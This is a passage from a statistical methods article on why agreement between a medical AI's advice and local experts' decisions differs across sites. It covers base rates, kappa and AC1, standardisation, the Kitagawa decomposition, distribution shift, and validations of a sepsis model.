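The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an agreement rate of 85% has odds of 5.67 to 1 and log-odds of 1.73. β₀ is the log-odds for an average expert at an average site, and x stands for features of the case, such as its severity. u is the site's departure from the average, and v is the expert's departure from the rest of the site. The model assumes that u and v each follow a normal distribution around zero. The variance of u is the between-site variance, and the variance of v is the variance between experts within a site. *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes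 and effects* (Aoyama, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a readable introduction to such models as applied to patients, doctors and hospitals.

A variance in log-odds means little to most people, so Aoyama and colleagues recommend converting it to a median odds ratio. Imagine picking two sites at random, giving each the same kind of case, and dividing the higher odds of agreement by the lower. The median odds ratio is the median result over all such pairs. If σ² is the between-site variance, the formula is:

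median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 × √(2σ²)) ≈ exp(0.95σ)

A median odds ratio of 1 means the sites don't differ. If σ is 0.4, the median odds ratio is 1.46, roughly the difference between 85% agreement at one site and 79% at another. The Dutch intensive care units had a median odds ratio for death of 1.21 overall and 1.13 within the 95% limits.

Median odds ratios compare odds but are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Aoyama and colleagues cite a median odds ratio of 3.51 for whether surgical patients at 79 Ontario hospitals saw a physician before their operation, and describe one patient as 3.51 times more likely to do so than a similar patient at another hospital. But if the chance at one hospital is 50%, odds 3.51 times as high mean a chance of 78%, which is only about one and a half times as high.

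The same formula works for experts. *Chronic polytherapy after myocardial infarction* uses it to compare general practitioners within the same health district. Suppose σ is 0.4 for sites and 0.7 for experts. Two experts at the same site then have a median odds ratio of 1.95. For two experts at different sites, the variances add, and the ratio is 2.16. Who judges a case would then matter far more than where, and a table of rates by site would be misleading.

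### Sites with one reader

Suppose a rural hospital has a single radiologist, and agreement with the AI is unusually low there. Every case has the same u and v, so the data only show their sum, no matter how many cases are collected. A sceptical radiologist at an ordinary hospital would produce the same records as an ordinary radiologist at a hospital with a poor scanner.

The software will still print separate estimates for the hospital and the radiologist. With the variances above, 0.16 for sites and 0.49 for experts, it would attribute a quarter of the hospital's departure from the average to the hospital and three quarters to the radiologist. That split is based only on experts varying more than sites elsewhere, because there is no evidence about this particular radiologist. The evaluators could get some by asking a radiologist from another hospital to read a sample of the scans, or by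 asking the local one to read scans from elsewhere.

Using a few readers instead of one reduces the uncertainty but still leaves a lot. If experts vary as much as in this example, a site's average over three of them has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, even if each has read thousands of cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that evaluations of medical AI usually allow for differences among cases but not among readers. They reanalysed a study in which an AI called CheXNet had detected pneumonia on chest X-rays significantly better than four radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.77. The radiologists scored 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83 once the calculation allowed for differences among them as well as among cases. This makes the AI's lead look much less certain, but it doesn't prove the original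 study wrong, because the reanalysis used a different measure and read the radiologists' results off a published graph.

### Shrinkage

Multilevel models also pull each site's estimate towards the average, an effect called shrinkage, which is strongest for small sites. The estimate is roughly a weighted average, on the log-odds scale, of the site's own rate and the overall rate. The weight on the site's own rate is the between-site variance divided by the sum of that variance and the site's sampling variance.

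Suppose the overall rate is 85% and the between-site variance is 0.16. A site with 12 agreements in 20 cases has a sampling variance of 1/12 + 1/8, or 0.21, so its own rate gets a weight of 0.43 and the estimate moves from 60% to 76%. A site with 300 agreements in 500 cases gets a weight of 0.95, and its estimate moves only from 60% to 62%. Most of the time the 76% will be closer to the truth than the raw 60%, because a rate that low in 20 cases is probably partly due to chance. But if the AI really is failing at a small site, shrinkage makes the failure look milder.

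The model also changes what counts as unusual, because it compares a site with the estimated spread of all the sites, whereas a simple funnel plot compares it with a single target. When Pavlou and colleagues applied three methods to heart surgery deaths at 41 hospitals, three hospitals were flagged by at least one method, but only one was flagged by all three methods. If a site stands out under only one method, its cases are worth looking at, but that is not enough reason to switch off the AI.

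### Pooled studies

Often nobody has the individual cases, only a rate and a number of patients from each study. Reviewers then use the statistics of meta-analysis. Cochran's Q measures whether the results vary more than chance would predict:

Q = Σw(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a study's result, such as its log-odds of agreement, w is one divided by that result's sampling variance, and ȳ is the weighted average of the results. If k studies differ only by chance, Q should be about k − 1. For the four lung cancer studies, Q is 62, whereas chance alone would give about 3.

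I² is the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain, (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if that is negative. For the lung cancer studies it is 95%. Tau-squared (τ²) is the variance of the true results between studies, like the between-site variance in the multilevel model. A standard method gives 0.59 for the lung cancer studies, so τ is 0.77 and the median odds ratio is about 2.1.

I² compares the spread between studies with the sampling error within them, so it doesn't measure the size of the spread itself, although people often read it that way. Higgins, who helped to invent the index, and López-López stress this point in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (2025). Bigger studies have less sampling error, so I² rises with study size even if the spread stays the same. Suppose sites' true agreement rates average 90% with a standard deviation of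 two percentage points, which few people would worry about. I² would be around 31% with 100 cases per site and around 98% with 10,000. If the standard deviation were eight points and each site had only 30 cases, I² would be about 68%, which is lower than the 98% for sites that differ much less.

A high I² is normal for studies that estimate a simple proportion, as agreement studies do. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence in which the median I² was 96.9%. It also matters which result an I² refers to. The 83% that Zhou and colleagues report for Watson concerns how much the difference in agreement between early and advanced cancer varied from study to study, not how much agreement varied between hospitals.

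A prediction interval is more useful, since it estimates the range in which the true rate at a new, similar site would probably fall. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* (Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting it along with τ. The usual formula is ȳ ± t√(τ² + V), where ȳ is now the average from a model that allows for τ², V is the variance of that average, and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The lung cancer studies average 81%, with a confidence interval of 67% to 90% and a prediction interval of 10% to 99%.

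That range is almost useless, but it fairly describes what four very different results tell us about a fifth hospital. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* uses a rougher formula, the average plus or minus 2τ, which would give 48% to 95%. This formula treats τ as known, but four studies give only a very rough estimate of it.

### How base rates change agreement

A difference in agreement that is too large for chance may still come from the sites' base rates. Suppose the AI and the expert make errors independently, given whether the case is truly positive. Let b be the base rate, S sensitivity and C specificity, with subscripts a for the AI and h for the human expert.

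In a truly positive case, both say yes with probability SaSh and both say no with probability (1 − Sa)(1 − Sh). In a truly negative case, both say no with probability CaCh and both say yes with probability (1 − Ca)(1 − Ch). Weighting the two kinds of case by how common they are gives the agreement rate:

p = b[SaSh + (1 − Sa)(1 − Sh)] + (1 − b)[CaCh + (1 − Ca)(1 − Ch)]

At two hypothetical sites, the AI has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and the experts have 0.80 and 0.98. The AI and the experts agree on 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of the positive cases and on 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of the negative ones. Site A might be a screening clinic with a base rate of 5%, and site B a specialist hospital with a base rate of 40%.

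At site A the agreement rate is 0.05 × 0.71 + 0.95 × 0.932 = 92.1%. At site B it is 0.40 × 0.71 + 0.60 × 0.932 = 84.3%. The AI looks almost eight points worse at the hospital, but neither it nor the experts are any less skilled there. The full tables, per 1,000 cases, are:

| AI's advice | Expert's decision | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35 | 273 |
| Yes | No | 55 | 97 |
| No | Yes | 24 | 59 |
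| No | No | 886 | 571 |

The formula also limits how much base rates can explain. With these skills, agreement must lie between 71% (if every case is positive) and 93.2% (if none is), so a site with 50% agreement would need some other explanation.

With sensitivity and specificity from an earlier trial, one can put each site's base rate into the formula and compare the predicted agreement with the observed rate. If site B had reported 76% agreement on 400 cases, the interval would be 72% to 80%, well below the predicted 84.3%, and base rates alone wouldn't explain the difference. If the base rate is unknown but the expert's accuracy is known, the base rate equals (the expert's rate of saying yes − (1 − Ch)) / (Sh + Ch − 1). The experts at site A say yes in 5.9% of cases, which gives (0.059 − 0.02)/0.78, or 5%. Under stronger assumptions, one can estimate the accuracy of both the AI and the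 experts from the two tables alone.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes independent errors. Difficult cases tend to be difficult for everybody, so the AI and the expert will often make the same mistake. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, if errors were independent, both judges would be expected to miss the same one or two of the 51 positive cases, but they missed the same six. The formula predicts 90.9% agreement, but the actual agreement was 95.9%.

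Shared errors also weaken the effect of the base rate. If the AI and the experts shared as many errors as their accuracy allows, agreement would be 96.9% at site A and 96.2% at site B. The eight-point gap therefore depends on errors being independent, and real base-rate effects could be much smaller. The example also assumes equal sensitivity at both sites, which may be wrong if a specialist hospital's positive cases are more advanced and easier to spot.

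### Kappa

Site A's high agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because both the AI and the experts say no to nearly everything there. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. It starts from the agreement that would arise if the two judges' decisions had nothing to do with each other but each kept the same overall rate of saying yes. At site A the AI says yes in 9% of cases and the expert in 5.9%, so chance agreement is 0.09 × 0.059 + 0.91 × 0.941, or 86.2%. Kappa is then the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

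κ = (p − pe)/(1 − pe)

where pe is chance agreement. For site A this is (0.921 − 0.862)/(1 − 0.862), or 0.43. At site B the AI says yes in 37% of cases and the expert in 33.2%, so chance agreement is only 54.4% and kappa is 0.66.

The agreement rate is therefore higher at site A and kappa is higher at site B, though the skills are identical. A popular scale for kappa, which its inventors called arbitrary, would label agreement "moderate" at site A and "substantial" at site B. A manager who took these labels at face value might order an investigation of site A, the screening clinic, when its kappa is lower only because fewer of its patients are sick.

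Kappa can be zero even when two judges almost always agree. If an expert approves all of 100 applications and the AI approves 98 of them, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is exactly zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets of its data in which one annotator had given every item the same label. If both judges give every item the same single label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

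Kappa is also imprecise where positives are rare. With 200 cases, site A would have only about seven in which both the AI and the expert said yes. A simple approximation gives an interval for its kappa of 0.16 to 0.70, which includes site B's value.

### Alternatives to kappa

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no decisions, its estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two judges' rates of saying yes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this estimate can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1. Supporters of AC1 think the cap makes sense because experts who nearly always say no are mostly not guessing. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* describes pairs of clinicians who agreed on a diagnosis of schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565,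 had an AC1 of 0.757, and the paper considers the AC1 value a more reasonable reflection of how often they agreed.

That complaint about kappa is fair, but AC1 has a worse problem when used to evaluate an AI. A program that always says no would match the expert at site A in 94.1% of cases, more often than the real AI does.

| Measure | Site A | Site B | Site A, program that always says no |
|---|---|---|---|
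| Agreement rate | 92.1% | 84.3% | 94.1% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Positive agreement | 47% | 78% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 96% | 88% | 97% |

The useless program has a higher AC1 than the real AI, but its kappa is zero, as it should be. Kappa is therefore better for checking whether an AI's advice tracks the expert's decisions at all, while AC1 is better for checking whether two annotators label consistently when one label dominates. Their values are not interchangeable, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's verbal labels to AC1.

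Neither should be used to compare skill across sites with different base rates. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* offers a test of whether AC1 is the same in several groups, such as sites. Given enough cases, the test would correctly detect a difference in AC1 between sites A and B, even though the AI and the experts are equally good at both.

Some papers, including *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), also report a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa. For yes-or-no decisions, this equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so it gives no information beyond the agreement rate.

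The last two rows of the table separate agreement on yes from agreement on no. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases in which both answers are yes, divided by the total number of yeses from the AI and the expert. Negative agreement is the same for no. At site A, these measures show that the AI and the experts mostly disagree about which few patients have the condition. But both measures also depend on the base rate, so the difference between 47% and 78% isn't evidence that anyone at site A is less skilled.

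The plain agreement rate is still useful for planning because it shows how many disagreements staff will have to handle, about 80 per 1,000 cases at site A and nearly 160 at site B. It's also easy to explain to people who have never heard of kappa.

Where experts often disagree with each other, kappa may not distinguish one AI from another. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* reports that the kappas between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and individual doctors overlapped completely with those between pairs of doctors. The paper treats this as a weakness of kappa, but it might also mean that the model really agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

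Evaluators should publish all four counts for every site, because readers can calculate every measure in the table from the counts but can't recover the counts from a kappa alone. If the advice has more than two options, evaluators should publish a full cross-table of what the AI advised against what the experts chose. Alongside these, they should report how many experts each site had and how many cases each expert judged.

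## Separating different cases from different decisions on like cases

If chance and base rates can't explain the gap in agreement between two sites, the next step is to compare agreement on similar cases. A specialist hospital usually sees harder cases than a general one, and AIs and experts tend to agree less on hard cases. Demographers have long dealt with the same problem when comparing death rates between towns with different age distributions.

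### Direct standardisation

Take two new hypothetical sites, again called A and B, where evaluators have sorted the cases into routine and complex.

| | Share of A's cases | Agreement at A | Share of B's cases | Agreement at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 90% | 40% | 88% |
| Complex | 20% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 82% | 100% | 65.2% |

Direct standardisation recalculates every site's agreement rate on one common case mix. The evaluators multiply each site's rate for each type of case by that type's share of the common mix, then add the results. If the common mix is 60% routine and 40% complex, site A's rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, and site B's is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.8%. The gap shrinks from 16.8 percentage points to 1.2.

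The choice of common mix makes little difference here, since the gap would be 1.6 points on site A's mix and 0.8 on site B's. But suppose site C has 95% agreement on routine cases and 40% on complex ones, while site D has 85% and 60%. C leads by 84% to 80% on site A's mix, but D leads by 70% to 62% on site B's. No single adjusted figure describes such sites fairly, so evaluators should also publish the rate for each type of case. They should choose the common mix before they see the results. The combined cases of all the sites are a reasonable default.

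### The Kitagawa decomposition

A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 splits a gap into a part due to case mix and a part due to different decisions on like cases. Let a and b be the shares of a type of case at the two sites, and p and q the agreement rates on it. Then, adding over the types of case:

gap = Σ(a − b)(p + q)/2 + Σ(p − q)(a + b)/2

The first sum is the case-mix part. Routine cases contribute 0.4 × 0.89 and complex cases −0.4 × 0.50, for a total of 15.6 points. The second sum is the like-for-like part, 0.02 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4, or 1.2 points. Together they account for all 16.8 points.

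Both parts are estimates. With 400 cases at each site, the 95% confidence interval for the like-for-like part runs from about −5 to +7 points, so these sites may not differ at all on similar cases.

Although case mix accounts for nearly all of the gap between the sites, the AI's advice on complex cases may still be poor. It agrees with the experts on only half of those cases at both sites, and the calculation doesn't measure whether its advice on them is good. Site B has 300 disagreements on complex cases per 1,000 cases, and site A has 100. If the AI is usually the one in error, it gives three times as much bad advice on complex cases at site B.

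### Anaesthesia at six centres

Sites can also differ in the mix of decisions that the AI and the experts make. In *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026), Chinese researchers Chen, Xue and colleagues compared an AI's anaesthesia advice with anaesthetists' recorded decisions during 1,008 operations at six centres. The AI advised on propofol, which keeps patients unconscious, and on four drugs that correct blood pressure or heart rate. The anaesthetists never saw the advice. A decision counted as a match if the AI's recommendation and the anaesthetist's action fell within the same five-minute window.

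| Drug | Anaesthetists' decisions | AI's decisions | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
| The other four | 698 | 2,167 | 597 | 26.3% |
| All | 6,694 | 7,630 | 6,060 | 73.3% |

The agreement rate here is the number of matches divided by the number of separate occasions on which either side acted. Propofol accounts for 73% of those occasions, which is why the overall rate looks reasonably good.

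The paper describes performance as generally consistent across the centres, but overall agreement ranged from 49.8% to 94.2%. Agreement on propofol varied much less, from 86.5% to 95.6%. For overall agreement to fall to 49.8%, the other drugs must have made up at least 42% of decisions at the lowest centre, compared with 27% in the whole study. The mix of decisions therefore explains at least part of the spread.

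The propofol figure is also generous, because it measures only whether both sides changed the dose. A match can include one side wanting deeper anaesthesia and the other wanting lighter, which is hard to call agreement. Both sides changed the dose in the same direction in 68.6% of matches, and counting only those as agreement would cut the overall rate from 73.3% to 43.5%.

The mix of decisions depends partly on the AI, unlike the patients' ages. The AI recommended urapidil, which lowers blood pressure, 1,509 times, while the anaesthetists gave it 460 times. The AI applied fixed limits, such as a systolic pressure above 130, and the anaesthetists seem to have tolerated more variation. A centre whose patients often crossed those limits would have more disagreements, even if its anaesthetists behaved like those at other centres.

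Chen and colleagues also left out two drugs that only some centres used. If doctors at those centres treated low blood pressure with one of them, the AI's advice to give ephedrine would have counted as a disagreement. No experts reviewed the disagreements, so the study can't show whose decisions were better. Its formula also excludes the long periods when the AI and the doctors both correctly did nothing, so its 73.3% agreement rate isn't comparable with rates that include them.

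### Kinds of distribution shift

Standardisation works best when sites differ only in how many cases of each type they have. Other kinds of distribution shift can change the agreement rate within a type. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) introduced names for several of them, including population, prevalence and acquisition shift. The table shows the trace each would usually leave in a site's records.

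| What differs | Example | Agreement by subgroup | Model's confidence | Missing fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate or population shift) | Older patients | Similar to other sites, except for cases the model rarely met in training | Changes overall but not within familiar subgroups | Little change |
| Base rate (prevalence shift) | More patients have the disease | Can change even if skill does not | More cases with high scores | Little change |
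| Link between inputs and truth (concept shift) | A new treatment makes the same test result less dangerous | Falls in the affected subgroup if the experts know about the change | Little change | Little change |
| Recording (acquisition shift) | A different scanner or monitor | Falls where the affected data matter | May drop or stay the same | Often more gaps or odd values |

These traces are only clues, because a difference in the inputs doesn't by itself mean a difference in the patients. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs look different there, so investigators reweight the cases to match the first hospital, but this doesn't help. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same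 patient, and the remedy is to calibrate those readings.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares checks on a model's outputs with checks on the images themselves. Checking the outputs was better for detecting a change in how common a disease was. But with 250 mammography exams, it detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the methods that compared images detected at least 80%. To separate the two causes, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new disease rate, resample the old images to match it, and test again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to the disease rate.

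Even a large shift in the images a model receives may not worsen its performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners were new to the model. At one hospital, its AUROC fell by about 0.25. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the other hospital, AUROC rose slightly, although by one measure the images there had shifted about twice as much. The model was less confident at the hospital where it failed, with its estimated probabilities of a tumour clustered around 50%. Confidence is therefore worth checking, but two hospitals are too few to show that it always drops when a model fails.

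If the experts see the advice, their reactions to it can also affect the agreement rate. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples*, ran experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help. When predicting reoffending, people agreed with the AI less often on kinds of defendant missing from its training data. When guessing professions from short biographies, they agreed with it more often on cases unfamiliar to the AI. High agreement in an unfamiliar subgroup therefore doesn't show that the model handles it well.

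### The Epic sepsis model

Many of these differences can occur together, as they did among hospitals using a common AI model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model, supplied by the records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the original version's performance at nine hospitals, using over 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

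Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
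|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
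| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Flagged patients were more likely to have sepsis in Oregon than at MetroHealth, but sepsis was also more than three times as common in Oregon. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, about half of its flagged patients would have sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. That estimate is probably too high, because the model might do worse on patients as ill as Oregon's.

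The model did better in health systems where more sepsis cases began before or soon after the patient arrived. Wong and colleagues suggest that these cases are easier to recognise than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. They also point out that Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist centres, with sicker patients. Both explanations are plausible, but the differences occur together, so data from four health systems can't show how much each one matters.

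*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a second validation, in which the same version of a locally trained model ran silently on 198,494 encounters across one health system, Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.88 at academic hospitals and 0.90 at community hospitals. Among emergency patients, it was 0.92 for those who were not admitted and 0.75 for those who were. Performance therefore differed much more by admission status than by type of hospital.

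The overall AUROC was 0.89, well above the figure for admitted emergency patients, partly because the model can score the many people who go home below the few who are seriously ill. This probably helps explain the high figures at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was only about five hours. However, an AUROC compares patients across subgroups as well as within them, so it isn't a weighted average of the subgroup figures and can't be used in Kitagawa's formula. Evaluators have to compare the subgroups directly.

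The definition of sepsis affected the model's scores almost as much as the differences among the four health systems did. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions and found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. If one hospital used the first definition and another used the third, the model would seem to have a serious problem at the first hospital.

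The missing blood counts also matter. Epic advises against using first-hour scores when there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without one. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share of sepsis cases the model catches from 60% at both sites to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alert might have come too late to help many of these patients anyway, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know that it would have no usable score for nearly a third of sepsis cases.

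The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send many more false alarms, even though both used what the supplier calls the same model.

### Methods for records with many fields

Kitagawa's formula is easy to use with two types of case, but hospital records have dozens of fields, and dividing the cases by all of them would leave most groups nearly empty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore trains a second model to predict which site each case came from. The like-for-like comparison then uses a shared mix of cases, with the most weight on those that could have come from either site.

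With only two types of case, no second model is necessary. Their method gives each type a weight of ab/(a + b), where a and b are its shares at the two sites, and then scales the weights to add up to 100%. For the earlier sites A and B, the shared mix is 64% routine and 36% complex. The 16.8-point gap then has three parts:

- 6.4 points from moving from A's mix to the shared mix
- 1.3 points from different decisions on the shared cases
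- 9.1 points from moving from the shared mix to B's mix

The last part can reveal cases that are common at the new site but were rare in training. The developers could then collect more of them. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two case-mix parts can be somewhat arbitrary. They tested the method on census data and satellite images, not on expert advice.

An average can still hide a subgroup in which performance has fallen much further. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) search for such subgroups and then test which fields could account for the drop. They applied the method to a model that predicted unplanned readmissions, after moving the model from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

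The method flagged the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the differences in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The apparent difference between the patients was at least partly due to data processing.

Such tests need a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, the method detected a change in the inputs in 94% of trials, but a change in the link between inputs and outcomes in only 56%. A negative result from a hospital with a few hundred cases is therefore not reassuring.

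Most of these methods explain accuracy, but evaluators can adapt them to measure agreement by counting every disagreement with the local expert as an error. The like-for-like part then includes differences in the experts' habits as well as in the patients' diseases. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses a similar problem for brain scans by estimating how much of a drop in model performance comes from changes in scanners and how much from changes in how radiologists mark the images.

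### Unmeasured severity

All of these calculations treat cases as alike if their recorded details match. Suppose "complex" covers both moderate cases, with 60% agreement at every site, and severe cases, with 30%. If 80% of one hospital's complex cases are moderate, its agreement rate on complex cases will be 54%. If only 40% are moderate at another hospital, its rate will be 42%. Evaluators who know only that the cases are complex will find a 12-point like-for-like gap, even though the AI and the experts treat each kind of case the same way at both hospitals.

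A second study of anaesthesia shows how coarse the available categories can be. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's choice of general, regional or combined anaesthesia with the anaesthetists' choice for 1,965 patients. The two agreed in 84.3% of cases in Mexico and 88.7% in Italy, but chance could explain that gap because only about 150 of the patients were in Italy. Disagreement was 7.6% in general surgery and 28.6% in proctologic surgery, so a hospital's mix of specialties could easily move its overall rate by several points. Even hospitals with the same mix could perform quite different operations, and the study had no consistent record of the specific operation or of what the patient wanted.

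*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that unrecorded factors, such as a tumour's genetic changes, can alter the link between inputs and outcomes just as different standards of care can. Evaluators can't separate these causes with statistics alone, but they can ask clinicians from elsewhere to grade the severity of a sample of cases from each site, without telling them where the cases came from. They can also calculate how large a hidden difference in cases would have to be to explain the gap in agreement. Suppose the AI agrees with doctors 30 points more often on one kind of case than on another. To explain a 12-point gap between two hospitals, the share of that kind of case would have to differ by 40 points between them. Doctors who know both hospitals can judge whether that is realistic.

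Some cases may also be missing from the comparison because a site records the outcome or the expert's decision only for certain patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's performance at a new hospital when the patients differ and some outcomes are missing. Its tests use American intensive care records, partly with simulated outcomes so that the researchers know the right answer.

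### Subgroups with no overlap

If site B treats transplant patients and site A never does, nobody knows how often the AI and the experts would agree on transplant patients at site A. Software may still fill in a number by extrapolating from other patients. It is safer to compare the sites only on the kinds of patient that both treat, and to report site B's transplant patients separately. If evaluators want a figure for all patients, they can give its upper and lower limits. With a common mix that includes 10% transplant patients, site A's standardised rate could vary by ten percentage points, depending on whether the AI and the experts would agree on none or all of those patients.

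In detailed data, the overlap between sites can seem to vanish. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to tell which of several collections a chest X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. A method that uses only images that could have come from either site would have very few images to compare. However, the model may have recognised scanner settings or image processing, which don't necessarily make a patient harder to diagnose. Evaluators can often restore some overlap by matching patients on medically relevant features, such as age and symptoms, instead of on the whole image.

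### Variables that local practice creates

Adjustment can even create a gap where none exists. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which a more sensitive test moves patients from one disease stage to another although their health hasn't changed. Suppose a hospital has 60 patients with early cancer, where agreement is 90%, and 40 with advanced cancer, where it is 50%. A better scanner then reclassifies ten of the early patients as advanced, and the AI and the doctors agree on seven of those ten. If nobody's treatment or advice changes, the table becomes:

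| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 54 of 60 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Advanced cancer | 20 of 40 (50%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| All patients | 74 of 100 (74%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Agreement has risen in both groups but stayed the same overall. If a second hospital has identical patients but still uses the old scanner, standardising to the second hospital's mix gives agreement of 78% at the first hospital and 74% at the second, a four-point gap that comes entirely from the adjustment.

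The same thing can happen with any category that depends on local decisions. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with plenty of intensive care beds may admit milder cases to them, in which case its intensive care patients wouldn't be comparable to another hospital's. Even the sepsis label in both validations depends on practice, because the main definition requires doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A hospital that orders them more readily will record more sepsis among equally ill patients.

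Evaluators should therefore adjust first for facts that exist before local staff make any decisions, such as age, existing illnesses and vital signs on arrival. Disease stage, type of ward and tests ordered also carry information about severity, so evaluators can add these in a second calculation and report both results. If the like-for-like gap changes a lot, they need to find out how each site assigns stages, beds and tests before interpreting it.

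## Finding out which side is wrong when they disagree

If agreement still differs among similar cases, the next task is to find out who was right when the AI and the local experts disagreed. The easiest method, assuming that the experts were right, makes the AI look worse than it is. Hui and Walter pointed this out about computer diagnosis in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980).

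The assumption can also make the AI's accuracy appear to differ between sites. In the earlier example on base rates, the AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% at both the screening clinic and the specialist hospital. Scored against the local experts, it would appear to have a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 94% at the clinic, and a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85% at the hospital.

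Better evidence can come from later outcomes, an independent test, outside experts who judge the cases blind, or a statistical model of the unknown truth. These are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, but the stronger sources often cover only some of the cases.

### Later outcomes

The best evidence, when it exists, is what happens to the patient or defendant afterwards, because that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the case. The main drawback is that it takes time.

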